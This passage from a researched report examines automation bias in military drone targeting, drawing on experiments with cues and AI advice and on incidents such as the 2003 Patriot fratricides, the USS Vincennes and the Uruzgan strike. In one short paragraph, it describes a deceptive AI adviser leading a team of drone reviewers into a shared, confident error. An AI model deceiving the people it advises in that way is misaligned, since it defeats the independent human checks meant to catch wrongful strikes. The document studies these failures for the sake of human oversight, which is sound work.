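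In the 2000 account, half of the participants steered through the terrain, while the other half watched a route that someone else had chosen. Steering had no direct effect on trust, but according to Yeh it took mental effort, which affected performance when the cues were unreliable. This is probably a bigger problem for a small-drone pilot, who flies and searches at once, than for a two-person Reaper crew.

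### Why the most helpful cue did the most harm

The experiments so far mainly concerned objects the software had not marked. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied what people do when the software marks the wrong object. Their 56 participants, students on a psychology course in Colorado, wore a headset that draws graphics over the real room. Forty-eight objects, each built from five coloured toy blocks, stood around them. On every trial, a participant studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find that object.

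Sometimes they had no help. On other trials they had one of three cues:

- An arrow pointed to the object and became a circle when the participant looked at it.
- A minimap showed the room from above, with a yellow box around the object.
- A picture of the object stayed on the display, with no indication of where the object was.

The cues were always right for half of the participants, but failed on 17 per cent of trials for the other half. On those trials, the object had been replaced by a look-alike that differed in details such as colour and shape, and the arrow and the minimap led to the look-alike. Participants were supposed to respond by selecting a blue block that meant "not present". This group had been told that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

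| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Search time compared with no cue | About 10 seconds faster | Slower |
| Right answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Right answers when the cue failed | 13% | 43% |

Without any cue, people were right about 65 per cent of the time. The arrow greatly improved accuracy when it was right, but when it was wrong, almost nine people in ten followed it. Results with the minimap were nearly the same.

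Warden and colleagues also report error rates on the failed-cue trials of about 92 per cent for the arrow and minimap and 60 per cent for the picture. The 60 per cent figure fits the table, but 92 per cent looks a little high, since 13 per cent right leaves 87 per cent wrong. None of these percentages is precise, because each participant in this group saw only two failures of each cue, which gives 56 trials per cue across the group. The gap between the arrow and the picture is nevertheless far too large to be chance.

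The paper explains the gap with a simple model of search time. Suppose a person looks at one object after another until the right one turns up. Let *n* be the number of other objects, *T* the time to look at one and rule it out, and *a* the time to confirm the right one and press the button. On average the person gets through half of the objects first, so:

- With no cue, the search takes *a* + *nT*/2.
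- With an arrow, it takes *a* + *T*, because there is only one object to look at.
- With a minimap, it takes *a* + *T* plus the time needed to turn a view from above into a direction in the room.
- With a picture, it takes *a*′ + (*n* − *x*)*T*/2, where *x* is the number of objects the person can skip because they are plainly the wrong colour or size, and *a*′ is a longer confirmation time.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, with 32 objects, *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.33 seconds. The model gives 4.6 + 32 × 0.33/2, or 9.9 seconds, with no cue and 4.9 seconds with an arrow. The measured times were about 10 and 5 seconds, but the group calculated *a* and *T* from those times, so the match only illustrates the model. With 48 objects and a *T* of about 0.4 seconds, an arrow saves roughly 24 looks, or about 9.6 seconds, which is close to the 10 seconds it saved in the 2023 experiment.

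An arrow saves time by removing nearly all of the search, but the person still has to decide whether the object is the one in the picture. With an arrow or a minimap, they have to compare the object with a fading memory of the picture, so they can easily accept a look-alike. Keeping the picture in view is slower, but it gives them more chances to notice that something is wrong, because they can compare colours and shapes piece by piece and have already looked at many other objects on the way.

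The response times fit this account. People who correctly overruled a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11. A crew that has watched a house for days can easily take an extra 30 seconds, but a small-drone pilot on a final approach doesn't have that long.

The comparison favours the picture, however, because on the failed trials the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the right one, which wasn't in the room. Even with accurate information, people with the picture got more than half of these trials wrong. Some of those mistakes must be ordinary confusion between similar objects, which also happens to people with no cue. Warden and colleagues estimate that such confusion accounts for about half of the errors with the picture, and that following the cue accounts for most of the errors with the arrow and the minimap. They take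 the rate of ordinary mistakes from the trials with no cue, which is a rough guide because spotting an object that is there is a different task from realising that it isn't.

The more an automated aid helps when it works, the more damage it does when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The arrow still helps on average. With one cue in six failing, the table implies that people using the arrow would be right about 76 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent with the picture and 65 per cent unaided. The picture would become the more accurate cue if more than about 23 per cent of cues failed. This assumes that people behave the same way at every failure rate, and the 2001 experiment suggests they don't. An average also treats all errors alike, although failing to find a vehicle means losing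 an opportunity and picking the look-alike could mean firing on the wrong car. If one cue in six failed, about 17 out of 100 arrows would point at the wrong object, and people would select it around 14 or 15 times.

Checking can cause errors even when the cue is right. In the group whose cues never failed, accuracy with the best cue was 92 per cent, though following it blindly would have scored 100. The instructions told this group that the cue was always correct, but also asked them to check the object against the picture. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software will sometimes overrule it wrongly, and a commander who counts only the errors that reviewers catch will miss these mistakes.

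### Compliance and reliance

Operators can depend on alerts in two ways. Compliance is acting on an alert when one appears, as when a sensor operator swings the camera to a new box on the screen. Reliance is being less watchful when there is no alert, as when the same operator leaves an unmarked stretch of road unexamined. These can occur separately, so a crew may question every box and still never search the unmarked areas.

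False alarms mainly reduce compliance. An operator who has seen ten boxes drawn around a parked tractor takes longer to look at the eleventh box or ignores it, even though it may mark a rocket launcher. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so an operator who has seen the software overlook a truck starts searching the raw video again. This is slow and tiring, but it restores some of the attention that the cues had drawn away.

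The separation isn't complete, because a crew that has had many false alarms may stop trusting the whole system. Warden and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people adjust more to false alarms than to misses. One likely reason is that operators see the false alarms but seldom learn of the misses.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) observes that designers typically set the alert threshold low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The frequent alerts that result can produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore the system's advice and the human and software together perform worse than the designer expected. Testing the software alone can therefore overstate how much its detections will help the person using it.

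A strict threshold has a less visible effect on the operator. In the invented example of 10,000 objects given earlier, the strict setting left about 9,880 objects without a box, and only 30 of those were hostile. An operator who ignored everything without a box would be right about those objects 99.7 per cent of the time. Operators therefore reasonably learn from experience to rely on the boxes. But the same habit extends to things the software was never built to mark, such as a school sign, which a detector trained on vehicles and armed men leaves without a box.

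The difference between compliance and reliance matters for refusal because each leads to a different kind of wrongful strike. Too much compliance leads an operator to fire at something that isn't a target, while too much reliance leads the operator to fire at a real target without seeing the people next to it. Training operators to question every box addresses the first error but does little for the second, because the evidence against the strike may be in a part of the picture that has no box.

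### From the laboratory to a mission

The basic finding has held up for 25 years in studies with soldiers and students, using painted terrain and real rooms. It has had less independent testing than this range suggests, because Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who specialises in attention and displays, co-wrote the 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2023 papers and supervised Yeh's dissertation. The military samples had 8 and 16 people, which is enough to show that tunnelling happens but too few to estimate how often a trained crew would miss a bystander.

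The best way to draw a cue is less settled. In a 1998 experiment, people found the nuclear device beside a soldier somewhat more often when the display's marks moved with the terrain than when they stayed fixed on the display. The difference was in the same direction when the device was beside a cued tank, but it wasn't statistically significant. That would favour drawing boxes directly on the video. But Warden and colleagues cite a review of aircraft displays in which marks lined up with the outside world made pilots worse at noticing events the display did not show. They also describe a test with soldiers whose cues were right 85 per cent of the time. An arrow in the helmet display helped more than a cue on a handheld screen when it was right, but caused more trouble when it pointed at something harmless.

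*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) describes the choice between overlaying cues on the scene and showing them on a separate screen as a trade-off between clutter and scanning. Marks over the scene can cover things up, while marks on a handheld display force the user to look away from the scene to read them. A Reaper crew has to look away less because the video and the cue boxes share a screen, but the boxes can still cover parts of the video.

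Laboratory searches are also short and full of targets. In the 1998 experiment, every trial contained something to find and the session lasted about two and a half hours, whereas a surveillance crew can watch an empty road for most of a shift. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, came closer to those conditions. Their 131 participants spent two hours on surveillance tasks in a simulation with several drones and automation of differing reliability. The tasks were deliberately undemanding, and participants had to switch between subtasks, as real operators do. Even so, two hours is a fraction of a shift, and mistakes in a simulation can't kill anyone.

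Real operators should benefit from some conditions that the laboratory leaves out. They can wait, circle round, ask a colleague, or draw on weeks of watching the same street. They already know what a truck looks like, so a crude look-alike would fool them less often than toy blocks fooled students who had five seconds to memorise a target. They also have far stronger reasons to be careful. Other differences make their task harder. A child in the frame may be much rarer than one trial in ten, and the 1998 results suggest that people overlook what they don't expect. An operator who fails to notice a bystander may also destroy the evidence of the mistake, whereas a participant gets a new trial within seconds.

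The largest difference between the terrain experiment and drone operation may be the camera. In the experiment, the nuclear device stayed on the wall, and participants could find it by turning their heads. A drone operator who sees a box will often zoom in to check it, which is a sensible way to avoid the mistake that most of Warden and colleagues' participants made with a wrong arrow. But if the box marks a truck and a child is standing 30 metres away, zooming in to examine the truck carefully may leave the child outside the frame.

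## How often do people accept a wrong machine identification?

In published experiments, the rate at which people accept a wrong machine identification ranges from about 8 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. The low figure comes from military cadets who had already identified an aircraft themselves when an AI gave them a wrong answer. The high figure comes from Warden and colleagues' experiment, in which students followed an arrow to the wrong object. The cadets and students differed in what they could check and in whether they had already formed a view. In both respects, a drone operator is usually closer to the students.

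### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then did ten test rounds. In each round they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some or all of its features hidden. In most rounds a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, then gave its own answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The experimenters decided at random whether the team member's answer was right. They also told participants either that the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested.

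Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. They scored participants' AI background using questions about familiarity, experience and knowledge. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of that scale, peaked at 25 per cent in the lower middle, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it.

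The curve plots all switches, though, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean fewer corrections as well as fewer errors. Another result does suggest better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches prompted by an AI were corrections for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

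The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale up to 1, and only 25 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. It's reasonable to conclude that a little familiarity with AI can raise acceptance, but how far real expertise lowers it is much less certain.

Skill at the task made a similar difference. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

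### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials analysed, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, as estimated by the paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

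| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Because the experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, about half of it should have been wrong. Halving the denominator to count only the wrong advice doubles the simple rates, which brings them very close to the regression's. These higher rates estimate how often people accept a wrong identification. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 switches, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

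Even 8.3 per cent slightly understates how often cadets abandoned a right answer when the AI contradicted it. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted a cadet only when the cadet's first answer was right. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If they did equally well in the test, wrong advice contradicted them in about 199 trials, and they changed their answer in 20 of those, or one in ten.

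Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI probably explain the cadets' advantage, but they say they can't prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain it. The cadets were much better at the task. The public scored only 52 per cent in practice, when guessing would score about 50, and someone who is guessing loses little by switching answers. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers earning course credit, 72 per cent of them were men (compared with 43 per cent of the public sample), and they took the test three years later, when far more people had used an AI chatbot.

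The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and about equally often for an AI and a human. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was as likely to be wrong as the untested one. The paper treats the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. The cadets had no way to check the claim about testing, and an operator reading a supplier's accuracy figure may be in the same position.

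### What a real operator would not have

Two features of this test made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had a view to defend. The picture they saw was also accurate, and in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, it showed enough to determine the right answer.

A drone operator often has neither advantage. The box and the vehicle appear together, so the operator's first impression already includes the label. The software may also have chosen which vehicle to show and written the summary beside it. The harder rounds of the experiment, in which one feature was completely hidden, came closer to the operator's situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of the automation-bias figures because participants could not verify the advice. Their figures therefore show how often people abandon a judgement they could support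 from an accurate picture, not how much an operator depends on a feed that software has selected and marked.

The lack of both may partly explain why so many of Warden and colleagues' participants followed a wrong arrow, though that experiment differed in many other ways.

Asking operators to judge first may not make them fully independent either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from a biased AI. In the third experiment, they kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped and carried the bias over to ambiguous images. By the same process, an operator who has spent months with a detector that mistakes long tools for rifles might start making the same mistake before the detector draws a box.

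### Shoot or hold fire

An Australian Army study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024), came closer to the operator's job. It tested 81 trainee officers from all three services. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera in one set of clips, a phone in the other). The trainee clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

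Some clips had no labels, some had correct ones and some had wrong ones, drawn to look like the output of commercial recognition software. The labels were on the screen from the start, so nobody had a first answer to defend, and they still had no statistically significant effect on decisions. These are the results for the set of clips with the rifle and the camera:

| Share of decisions that were right | Clear video (54 people) | Blurred video (27 people) |
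|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

In the blurred clips, people did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, a difference almost certainly due to chance. This result makes it harder to attribute the low West Point rates to the order of events alone, and suggests that people resist a wrong label quite well when they can see the object.

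This experiment does not show that operators ignore labels in general. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, who report the same experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, say they had warned participants that labels could be wrong. About half of the labels were wrong by design, so ignoring them was sensible, and many trainees said that they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. There was no time pressure, and some trainees complained that the clips were too slow. With only 27 people in the blurred round, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Trainees in that round reported being influenced by the labels more often, but their decisions showed no matching change.

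The trainees' own identifications were not very reliable. When a figure in military clothing held a rifle in clear video, the study's model gives a 94 per cent chance of a right decision. When the same figure held an oddly shaped camera, the chance fell to 32 per cent, so about two-thirds of those decisions were to shoot. The study also reports that trainees were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire. That doesn't fit the camera result, and the figure is probably the share of decisions to hold fire that were right. Trainees stayed very confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

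### Other tasks with drones and killing

Some results outside these two tests suggest higher acceptance. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people overtrusted unreliable AI advice on life-or-death decisions, with drone strikes as the motivating example. This is a reason not to treat the West Point rate as typical.

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people managed several drones with an agent that recommended actions. They followed its recommendations in most instances, and for some types of command about 63% of actions (4.25 of every 6.75) came directly from its advice. They also preferred to handle alerts the agent had listed, although they handled many others too. These figures measure how much the agent directed people's work, but following its advice was not automation bias if the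 advice was usually good.

Shared advice can weaken a group of reviewers, just as a shared feed can. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), which describes a drone-team experiment in virtual reality, explains that a group outperforms its members only if their errors are independent. A deceptive AI that advises everyone can lead them all into the same error and make them confident in it, so a commander gains nothing by giving more weight to the most confident member. Suppose each of three reviewers accepts a given wrong identification 10 per cent of the time. All three accept it once in a thousand cases if they err independently, but once in ten if they always err together.

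### What raises acceptance

The best-supported reason people accept a wrong identification is that the system has usually been right before. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Yeh and Wickens's results on reliable and unreliable target cues fit this pattern. Many experiments therefore probably understate the problem, because an operator who has watched a system be right for six months has far more reason to stop checking than their participants did. The aircraft advice and the Australian labels were wrong about half the time, and *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides on NASA-supported research, calls the error rates of about 30 per cent in its own earlier experiments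 unrealistically high.

Better software can still reduce the total number of errors that operators accept. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 identifications. The first is wrong 200 times, and its wary operators accept a quarter of those errors, or 50. The second is wrong 20 times, and its trusting operators accept 90 per cent, or 18. The second system is safer overall, even though its operators are much less likely to catch a given error. This applies when errors are accidental, but if somebody can choose when the system is wrong, the 90 per cent acceptance rate matters more than the total.

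The next factor is how hard the answer is to check. In Warden and colleagues' study, participants resisted a bad cue far more often when the picture of the right object stayed in view. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This result is limited evidence, because the harder rounds always came last and both hid features and gave people less time.

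For the same reason, their experiment can't isolate time pressure. The Australian study didn't include any. In Warden and colleagues' experiment, people who overruled the wrong arrow took a long time to respond, which shows that checking takes time but not what people do when a deadline cuts it short. It seems very likely that rushed operators accept more wrong identifications because they have less time to check, but the military experiments described here don't show how many more.

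Heavy workload could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong identification. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI assistance and found that overloaded users either defer to the system or stop using it, and that researchers don't know why some defer and others stop. The studies mostly concern data analysis in fields such as medicine. A surveillance crew ordered to use the software can't easily abandon it, so deference may be more likely there, but that is a guess. In Patton's (2023) doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, task difficulty is one of several contributors to dependence on an aid that is always present, along with trust, accuracy and past experience with the aid.

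A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms, which mainly affect compliance, from misses, which mainly affect reliance. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens used a simulated drone mission to separate the two effects under high workload. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) later studied the same question with a collision-avoidance aid for drones.

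The wording of a machine's identification may also affect whether people accept it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people and a software agent labelled targets as friendly or enemy. People distrusted the agent most when it reported what it "thinks" the label should be, and less when it reported that it had "marked" the target. The paper suggests that people take a finished mark at face value but ask for the reasons behind an opinion. The agent also had different amounts of authority in the two conditions, so the wording is only a possible cause. If it is the cause, a box drawn on the video is riskier than a stated opinion, because it looks like a decision already made.

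Some causes lie outside the operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists organisations as a source of automation bias, along with users and technical design. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the people who wrote the procedures. An experiment that leaves volunteers free to disagree with the algorithm can't detect this effect.

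### Is rejecting the machine the larger problem?

There is a serious case that people rely too little on machine advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, many times the rates at which they followed wrong advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, people often said that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. Dobos and colleagues think that under-reliance may be a real and persistent problem. It can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

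However, the 45 per cent figure is unreliable because its denominator seems too large. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the participant, but its total of 516 seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the AI disagreed or not.

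That changes what "rejecting correct advice" means. About 258 of the 516 trials should have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those 258 as rejections. If the cadets had disagreed with the AI in all 229, their first answers must have been wrong in almost nine of every ten trials with correct advice, although they were right 77 per cent of the time in practice. It is far more likely that in about 200 of the 229 the cadet was right and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

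On that reading, about 60 trials remain in which a correct AI contradicted a mistaken cadet, and the cadet refused the correction in about 30. This estimate is rough because it depends on how often the cadets' first answers were right. If the figure was 85 per cent, the refusal rate falls to about a quarter, and if it was 70 per cent, the rate rises above 60 per cent. Cadets probably resisted good corrections more readily than they accepted bad ones, but the number of real refusals was closer to the 20 cases of automation bias than to 229.

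Keeping a first answer was also a good policy in this experiment. When a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time disagrees with an adviser that is right half the time, the adviser is right in only 23 per cent of the disagreements. If the adviser were right 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent of the cadet's, it would be right in 85 per cent of them, and a cadet who kept the first answer would usually be wrong. Nobody told the cadets how accurate their adviser was. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in one's own answer.

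The comments in *Robots in the moral loop* are weaker evidence still, because people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. The comments also concern moral advice, and someone who won't let a computer decide whether a death is justified may still accept its identification of a vehicle as a truck.

The remaining kind of aversion follows a visible mistake, as when the Australian trainees stopped trusting correct labels after seeing a wrong one. This could be as dangerous as automation bias, depending on which label is rejected. An operator who dismisses a correct "enemy" label usually loses a chance to attack, but one who dismisses a correct "camera" label may shoot a photographer. The West Point results don't separate these errors, so a cadet who insisted that a friendly aircraft was an enemy counts the same as one who let an enemy pass.

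## What has happened when forces acted on machine-processed pictures?

In Iraq in 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had to make the kind of decision that the West Point cadets later faced in a test. Software classified an aircraft, and soldiers had a few minutes to accept or reject the classification. Twice the software was wrong and a battery fired, killing three allied airmen in total.

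Other well-known cases are less clearly examples of automation bias. In one, the machine's data were right and the crew misread them. In another, there was no recognition software. Most of the people involved were not flying drones but, like drone operators, they knew their target mainly from a display or database, or from someone else's description of one.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery tracks flying objects by radar, and its computers sort them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes, so they have no image of the object to compare with the label.

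On the night of 22–23 March 2003, one such screen showed a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Both crew members died when the aircraft was destroyed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, this happened three minutes after the classification.

The software analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, yet the Tornado still met its criteria for a missile, even though it was flying as one of a pair. According to The Cove, the programmed criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. In effect, the battery used a loose threshold, and each false alarm looked to the crew like an attack on them.

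The battery's crew made the check their procedures called for, identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a coded radio signal challenges an aircraft and its transponder replies. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder answers an IFF challenge, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence of which was coming. A wider air picture from headquarters would have been a better check, but the battery was operating on its own, which FlightGlobal links to the state of its communications equipment.

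The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures without negligence. The UK Ministry of Defence listed the battery's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures and isolation as contributory factors. These findings can both be right, but if the crew killed two friendly airmen while following its procedures, the main thing to explain is why the procedures allowed it.

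On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that the software had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was shown with the icon for an anti-radiation missile, that aircraft must have been the F/A-18.

The Board's figures show that a very accurate classifier can still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. (The software's own error rate was higher if crews caught other false classifications before firing.) But of the eleven objects that Patriots fired at in the Board's account, two (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. This is the base-rate problem from the earlier worked example,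 because harmless objects outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to 1.

The Army had designed the system's largely automatic routine for heavy missile attacks, which leave no time to question each track, and had trained operators to trust the software. CSET adds that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified aircraft. That person was formally in the loop, but given the training and the missing information, it's hard to see what would have led them to reject the shot.

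The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for a robust repair of the IFF system, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

CSET contrasts Patriot with the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In CSET's account, the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not recognise this. CSET treats this as harm caused by bias against automation. If that were accurate, the Vincennes would be the leading real example of algorithm aversion.

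The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting the code 6760 in IFF Mode III, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as capable of identifying an aircraft's type, and that this remained a human judgement. In his view, the sensor data had not clearly ruled out an F-14 fighter.

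The system held evidence that pointed towards an airliner, but it had not identified the aircraft as one, so the crew had no such identification to reject. A crew member had entered the "F-14" identification that the system held.

That label came from a brief signal early in the flight. An operator's IFF readout showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield that Flight 655 had just left. The setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away, so the reply may well have come from a military plane on the ground. The Mode II reply never recurred, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the civilian-type code. But the operator had announced an F-14, and the track kept that label, much as the man with the spade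 is still labelled an "armed person" after the frame that misled the detector has passed.

The crew's displays made the mistake hard to notice. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers every track's position, course, speed and identity. They could not show altitude in real time, which was on a small text readout at each console.

In the last minute or so, the petty officer coordinating the air picture repeatedly reported, shouting by the end, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own readout would have shown it climbing. Three others on watch agreed with him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to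 people".

Captain Will Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his display was set to show that fight. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment across the control room. His adviser had asked to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, and Rogers's superiors had agreed, but Rogers waited because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He turned the firing key when it was about ten miles away, some four minutes after he first heard of it.

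A glance at a readout would have shown the climb, as would a call to the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Its crew later confirmed both the climb and the civilian-type code. The Sides had its own radar, so it counted as an independent channel, and it was under Rogers's tactical control at the time.

Medical specialists who assisted the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive whatever doesn't fit. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The tapes can't resolve this because investigators could not extract the data on what the captain and his two senior officers had done at their consoles.

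In the crew's defence, Crowe also argued that the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in much the same way. Regional directives required ships to mark every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, so the crew needed evidence only to remove a hostile label. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance.

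Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, but nobody faced discipline.

### A convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone began following three vehicles near an American special forces team operating in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The drone's crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, watched the convoy for more than three hours without recognition software to draw boxes or suggest labels. They described the convoy to the ground commander as a group of fighters, and helicopters then attacked it. The vehicles were carrying Afghan civilians, including women and children, and the strike killed up to 23 of them.

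The video was unaltered but too coarse to show whether a long object was a rifle or something harmless, or whether a small figure was a child or a short man seen from above. The crew tended to resolve such doubts towards seeing a threat. When video analysts in Florida, who were watching the same feed, reported children, the crew objected, and over the morning "children" became "adolescents".

The crew could have taken the analysts' first description seriously. They could also have given more weight to the convoy's route, because the vehicles had turned away from the special forces team and were several miles off when the helicopters fired. The ground commander had less information, since he depended largely on what the crew told him by radio.

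Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and command posts that failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The military reprimanded or admonished several officers.

Almost every failure that critics attribute to targeting software was already present in the Uruzgan strike. The crew settled on an early label, later evidence didn't change it, and the people who fired acted on an identification they had not made. Uruzgan is therefore a useful baseline for judging failed strikes that involved software, since some of the error would often have happened without it.

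It is harder to say whether a detector would have helped. One that counted people reliably and marked small figures as possible children might have supported the analysts in Florida, but one that marked the long objects as weapons would have added support for what the crew already believed.

### Barisha in 2019 and the strikes in Somalia

Nine years later, in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software found the vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The attack on the vehicle killed two people and injured a third, whom Shabibi names as Barakat. He lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the other two were friends who were driving him home after the three of them had finished a day's work at an olive press.

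The public record shows no software error: the system correctly detected a vehicle. The ground commander, not the software, judged whether the people inside were hostile. He acted in haste partly because a vehicle moving 300 metres from the raid could have held fighters. A few more minutes of watching might have shown whether the three men behaved like farm workers or gunmen, but it isn't clear that he had that time.

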